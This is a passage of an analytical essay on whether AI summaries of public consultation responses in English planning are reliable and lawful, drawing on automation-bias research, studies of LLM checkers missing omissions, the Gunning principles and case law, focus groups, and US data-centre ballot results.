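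If officers are like the participants, they will notice a misspelt road name in a summary more often than they notice that a resident's "yes, provided that" has become a plain yes. But the participants were online workers with no stake in the emissions figures, whereas planning officers know their subject. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this difference matters a good deal. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. In all four, experts did the kind of task they do at work, and the studies that did find the bias in such experts found it to be much weaker.

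Expertise doesn't seem to remove over-reliance on AI. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

In another test, reported in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors reviewed AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. On average they missed two thirds of the drafts that contained factual errors or harmful omissions. But human review of notes made by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes.

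These results vary too widely to give a figure for planning, and none of them involved a planning officer. Officers will probably catch many errors and miss a worrying number. They may also have a harder job than some of the doctors, because a doctor who edits a note of her own consultation can compare it with what she remembers, while an officer who has read only the summary has nothing to compare it with.

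### What makes people check better

People rely less on AI if they have to decide before they see its answer, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. For a summary, the officer would read the letter and note its points before opening the tool's version. This takes as long as reading the letter properly, so a council short of time might do it only for the sample of letters it uses to check the summaries, where it would also give a more accurate error rate.

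The same research found that explanations reduce reliance on AI when checking its answer is much easier than doing the task alone. Citations make it easy to check whether a point in the summary appears in the letter. But to find points the summary missed, the officer has to read the whole letter, which is nearly the whole task.

Small amounts of extra work discourage people from flagging errors. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures than the other half and missed more errors, but their overall accuracy was no lower because they also rejected fewer correct figures. In a consultation, though, wrongly querying a good summary wastes a minute, while letting a bad one through may deprive a resident of her only chance of being heard. A council would therefore do better to give officers a button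 marked "something is missing" than to make them rewrite the summary on the spot.

It also matters who does the checking. Beck and colleagues had asked some participants a week earlier what they thought of AI, and the sceptical ones let fewer errors through. An officer who argued against buying the tool may therefore be the best person to check its work, and one who championed it is probably the worst. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, although it was only 75 pence.

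A second language model could do some of the checking, as in PlanAI. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested such checkers on medical notes. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error, and had checkers of several designs score the notes against a transcript of the medical consultation. When the error was an added or altered fact, the checkers gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

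Rewording the instructions or having the checkers vote didn't solve the problem. Splitting up the task helped. The model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the two versions of this method still flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions. This is a reason to doubt the claim that PlanAI's second model stops it missing key points, although planning letters differ from medical notes. PlanAI's makers could have the checker list the points in each submission first, but they should still expect it to miss some.

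It is less clear whether people share this weakness. *For the record* warns that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what isn't there, but Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. A council could test its own officers by removing one point from each of 20 summaries, mixing these in with the rest and counting how many the officers query.

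### The dilemma

PlanAI's makers want officers not only to check a sample but also to review the full original whenever they respond to a submission. That is good advice, but it removes much of the reason for using the tool, because officers still have to do the reading and mainly save time on writing. If they don't follow the advice, they base their response on the summary and cannot consider any point it leaves out.

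The ministry, MHCLG, replies that a good first draft frees officers for judgment, because they otherwise spend time summarising before they can begin the deeper analysis. Catherine McRory, a principal planning officer in Greenwich, called PlanAI a "powerful support tool" that doesn't replace officers' expertise. The argument has some merit. An officer who doesn't have to summarise each letter can read it with a more useful question in mind, such as whether the trees could go somewhere else. She can also check her reading against the draft, which may include something she skipped because she was tired by the nine-hundredth letter.

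This reply assumes that the officer reads the letters. People who revise a first draft usually know the material, which is how they recognise that something is wrong. The reply also assumes that officers will spend the time they save on judgment. MHCLG doesn't report how officers in the five pilot authorities used that time, and a council short of money might employ fewer officers instead. Reading is also the easiest step to skip under pressure, because the published summary looks the same whether or not anyone has read the letters.

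Whether officers can realistically read every submission depends on the size of the consultation. At two minutes each, 1,000 submissions about a shopping street would take one officer about 33 hours, or less than a week. A council can spare that time for a scheme that will last for decades. The 8,415 comments on the Greater Cambridge plan would take 280 hours, nearly eight weeks of one officer's time, and some would take far longer than two minutes each. Several officers could share the work, but then none of them would have read everything, and the tool's report might be the only document that covered all the comments.

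### The Gunning principles

English law sets some requirements for how councils consult. In the 1985 Gunning case, a judge quashed a decision by Brent, a London council, to close two schools because the council had not consulted parents lawfully. He accepted four requirements proposed by the barrister Stephen Sedley, now known as the Gunning principles. The UK Supreme Court restated them in 2014 in Moseley v Haringey. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014), neither that court nor its predecessor had previously approved them.

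1. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage. If it has already ordered the trees, it is too late.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently and respond. Fairness may also require it to consult on options it has rejected.
3. It must allow adequate time for people to consider the proposal and reply.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it makes its final decision.

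The Supreme Court also explained that the purpose of consultation is to improve decisions, by giving the decision-maker relevant information and having it tested, to spare people "the sense of injustice" they would otherwise feel, and to reflect the democratic principle. An accurate summary could serve the first purpose quite well. It is less clear that it would spare someone a sense of injustice if she found out that no one had read what she wrote.

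A consultation can meet the principles without being perfect. To win in court, an objector has to show that the consultation was so unfair as to be unlawful, which in practice usually means that something went "clearly and radically wrong". Judges look at the process as a whole, so a later stage can repair an earlier failing. The same standard applies when a council consults voluntarily.

### What happens when a point goes missing

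Courts have nevertheless overturned decisions because of a single neglected response. In 2017 the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime decided to close 36 police stations in London. The judges heavily criticised the consultation but upheld the decision for every station except Wimbledon. They held that closing Wimbledon police station was unlawful because the office had failed to consider a material point someone had raised about it, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Decision to close 36 police stations in London lawful, Divisional Court rules*.

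The government made a similar omission on national planning policy. The campaign group Talk Fracking responded to a consultation with scientific evidence about fracking and climate change, which the government did not take into account. A judge held that it was "unlawful to leave that material out of account", as Drill or Drop's *Campaigners win court challenge over government support for fracking* (2019) reports.

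The most instructive recent case concerns traffic orders rather than a planning application. Lambeth Council wanted to keep through traffic out of part of Dulwich, in south London. In June 2024 a group of local businesses and residents' associations gave councillors a 53-page presentation of its objections, with 23 questions. Someone forwarded it to two officers. In August, after the council had made the orders, officers told the group they hadn't seen the presentation, according to the group's representative.

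The High Court (2025) ruled in May 2025 that the council had wrongly failed to consider the "impressive" document, according to BBC News' *Low-traffic neighbourhood unlawful*. The judge rejected the group's other two grounds and didn't quash the orders straight away, Local Government Lawyer reported. In a commentary on the same site, lawyers described the duty to consider responses conscientiously as decisive.

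A summarising tool might have helped Lambeth. If the presentation had gone into a system that processes every submission, it could not have sat unread in somebody's inbox, and officers would have learned that it existed from even a poor summary. Because people lose documents too, a council that rejects these tools has to show that its own filing is better.

Another part of the judgment is more worrying for users of AI summaries, because it criticises a report that was accurate but left out important facts. Lambeth had held a drop-in event at a library, where the crowd was hostile and the officers all left for lunch at once, leaving nobody to talk to people who arrived during the break. The council's report stated only that the event gave local people an opportunity to look at the proposals and ask questions. The judge accepted that every word of this was accurate and called it "a masterclass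 in selective partial reporting". An officer who checked only whether each sentence was accurate would have found nothing to correct.

### Whether reading a summary is enough

Councillors have long decided planning applications from an officer's report without reading the public's letters, and courts accept this. According to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's complaint decision *London Borough of Southwark (25 011 950)*, a report needs to cover only the principal controversial issues, and it doesn't merit a challenge unless its overall effect is to mislead the decision-maker significantly on the key points. This test concerns what the decision-maker understood, so on that view a good summary is enough, and it shouldn't matter whether a person or a program wrote it.

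A councillor can rely on an officer's report because the officer has read the letters. If the officer wrote the report from an AI summary, the councillor is reading a summary of a summary, and nobody at the council has read the originals. Officers also decide most applications themselves. An officer who does so from an AI summary is relying on it as a councillor relies on a report, but has no colleague who knows what the letters contain.

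A court would probably ask first whether the important points reached the person who decided, and only then how they got there. If so, a council that reads only summaries is acting lawfully as long as they contain everything material, but may be acting unlawfully if they leave something material out. The council can't tell whether they do unless someone reads the submissions, or enough of them to justify some confidence.

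The Consultation Institute's *Can AI Transform Public Consultation Without Losing Trust?* describes AI-assisted consultation as not yet tested in court. The institute notes that a judge may examine a consultation long after it closed, when the supplier has withdrawn the model and the council can't use it to explain why something was left out. It therefore advises councils to record the model version, settings and instructions they used.

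The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis* argues that if an AI summary has omitted or mischaracterised what people said, the council has not given the conscientious consideration that the law requires. That seems too strong, since courts forgive officers' reports for leaving out minor points and would presumably treat AI summaries the same way. The institute also sells training on the subject. Still, its basic advice to check the output against the submissions before anyone decides, and to keep a record of the check, is sound.

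Lawyers have begun to examine the same problem in asylum decisions, where much more is at stake. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) covers two Home Office tools, one that summarises cases and one that searches for relevant policy. It warns that inaccurate information could become part of the decision, and finds the safeguards against this inadequate. A campaign group commissioned the opinion, and it does not bind any court. Asylum differs from planning because each decision concerns one person's own account. But the officer is in a similar position, with a fluent summary of a long file in front of her.

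Official guidance doesn't specify how much officials must read. DSIT calls Consult's output only a guide to the responses. Civil servants may use it in their full report after checking its quality. Practice abroad also varies. OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes a government consultation on regulating AI in high-risk settings, in which AI helped staff review and summarise many submissions while people still read and checked every one. In the consultation on its AI strategy, Canada's government had staff review the model's results at several stages. A government can therefore use AI and still have people read every response, though the OECD entry doesn't show how much time the AI saved.

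### What people in Cambridge thought

In January 2025 Green and colleagues ran two focus groups in Cambridge on using AI to summarise submissions. One had ten members of the public, including three councillors. The other had 14 people who deal with planning professionally or often, including planning agents and people from residents' associations, Historic England and the planning ministry.

Low trust in AI was the most common theme in both groups. People had seen such tools make mistakes, and worried that a summary would miss points or lose the detail of a long submission. The public group was more favourable, and most of its members accepted responsible use if people were involved throughout and the council was open about how the tool worked. The professionals focused on AI's limits, and many assumed the public would be entirely against it. Planning agents and others who often send in comments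 were the most sceptical.

The researchers noticed that participants held AI to a higher standard than they held officers. One participant wanted Greater Cambridge to publish all the summaries, which it already did. Another expected to be frustrated if AI cut a long report to a short summary, although officers had been shortening reports for years. Participants worried more about bias in the tool than about officers' mistakes and prejudices.

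Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the higher standard applied to AI summaries, but that standard is less inconsistent than it looks. An officer has to read a letter to summarise it, so even a clumsy summary from her is evidence that somebody read it, whereas a better one from PlanAI is not. The kinds of error differ too, since research cited by Beck and colleagues found that people working alone make fairly random errors, while those who correct a machine's suggestions leave more systematic ones. An officer's bad afternoon affects a few residents, but a tool that tends to drop remarks about wheelchairs may do so in every letter that contains one.

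The professionals raised this concern most directly. They disliked the idea of spending long hours on a submission only for AI to summarise it in seconds and no human to read it. They thought people might stop sending evidence or long documents. Officers might welcome shorter letters, but not if they left out useful evidence such as lorry counts.

People also asked who would answer for a mistake, since an AI can't. Green and colleagues reply elsewhere that planning officers and councillors make all the decisions. That doesn't establish who is responsible when a summary misleads them, and the focus group report recommends a new policy on this. A council could have a named officer sign each summary with a statement of what she did, such as "I read all 1,000 submissions" or "I read 50 and the tool's report". The woman who rang about her letter would then get a direct answer. The council would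 also have to give that officer enough time to do the work she signed for, because otherwise the signature would only identify someone to blame.

Two small groups can't show how common any of these opinions is. The planning service recruited the participants through its own networks, and its staff sat in on the sessions, as did the tool's makers. One participant remarked that people in Cambridge may be unusually receptive to technology. The researchers advise against generalising. The discussions are more useful for identifying questions that a council should be ready to answer.

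### Forty of 41 ballots

Many residents want to affect the result, and even a perfect reading of their letters wouldn't give them that. A council can study every letter, weigh it fairly and change nothing, and still meet both the Gunning principles and Arnstein's description of consultation.

Americans can sometimes bypass consultation by voting directly on local development. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose to limit development in 40 of the votes. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% approved a ban on data centres drawing more than 25 megawatts. The results were still unofficial when Tom Sanchez discussed them in Planetizen a month later. In a September count, 31 of 38 measures had begun as citizens' petitions. By early October, there had also been 42 attempts to remove local officials over data centre projects.

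Sanchez suspects that residents went to this trouble because the ordinary planning process looked closed to them or they didn't know it existed. In Palm Beach County, Florida, he writes, officials had put a proposed data centre on the list of routine items that commissioners approve quickly. Residents objected and asked for "the real information". The developer's project manager says the company met every transparency requirement, but in October the public still didn't know who would have used the building.

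The petitions are decent evidence that the ordinary process didn't satisfy their organisers, since few people would do the hard work of collecting signatures if they thought a letter to the planning department would be enough. But the Florida case only partly fits Sanchez's reading. The commissioners rejected the project by five votes to one after a meeting of more than 12 hours, so residents who pushed their way into the ordinary process did change the outcome.

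The votes don't show that people felt unheard. Someone may vote for fewer data centres because of noise, water or electricity bills, and might have voted the same way even if officials had read and answered every comment. The 41 places also aren't typical, since residents rarely petition for a vote where nobody minds the development. Sanchez doesn't blame AI for the frustration or expect it to help. Researchers could test his suspicion by asking voters in Trenton whether they had ever commented on a data centre and whether they got an answer.
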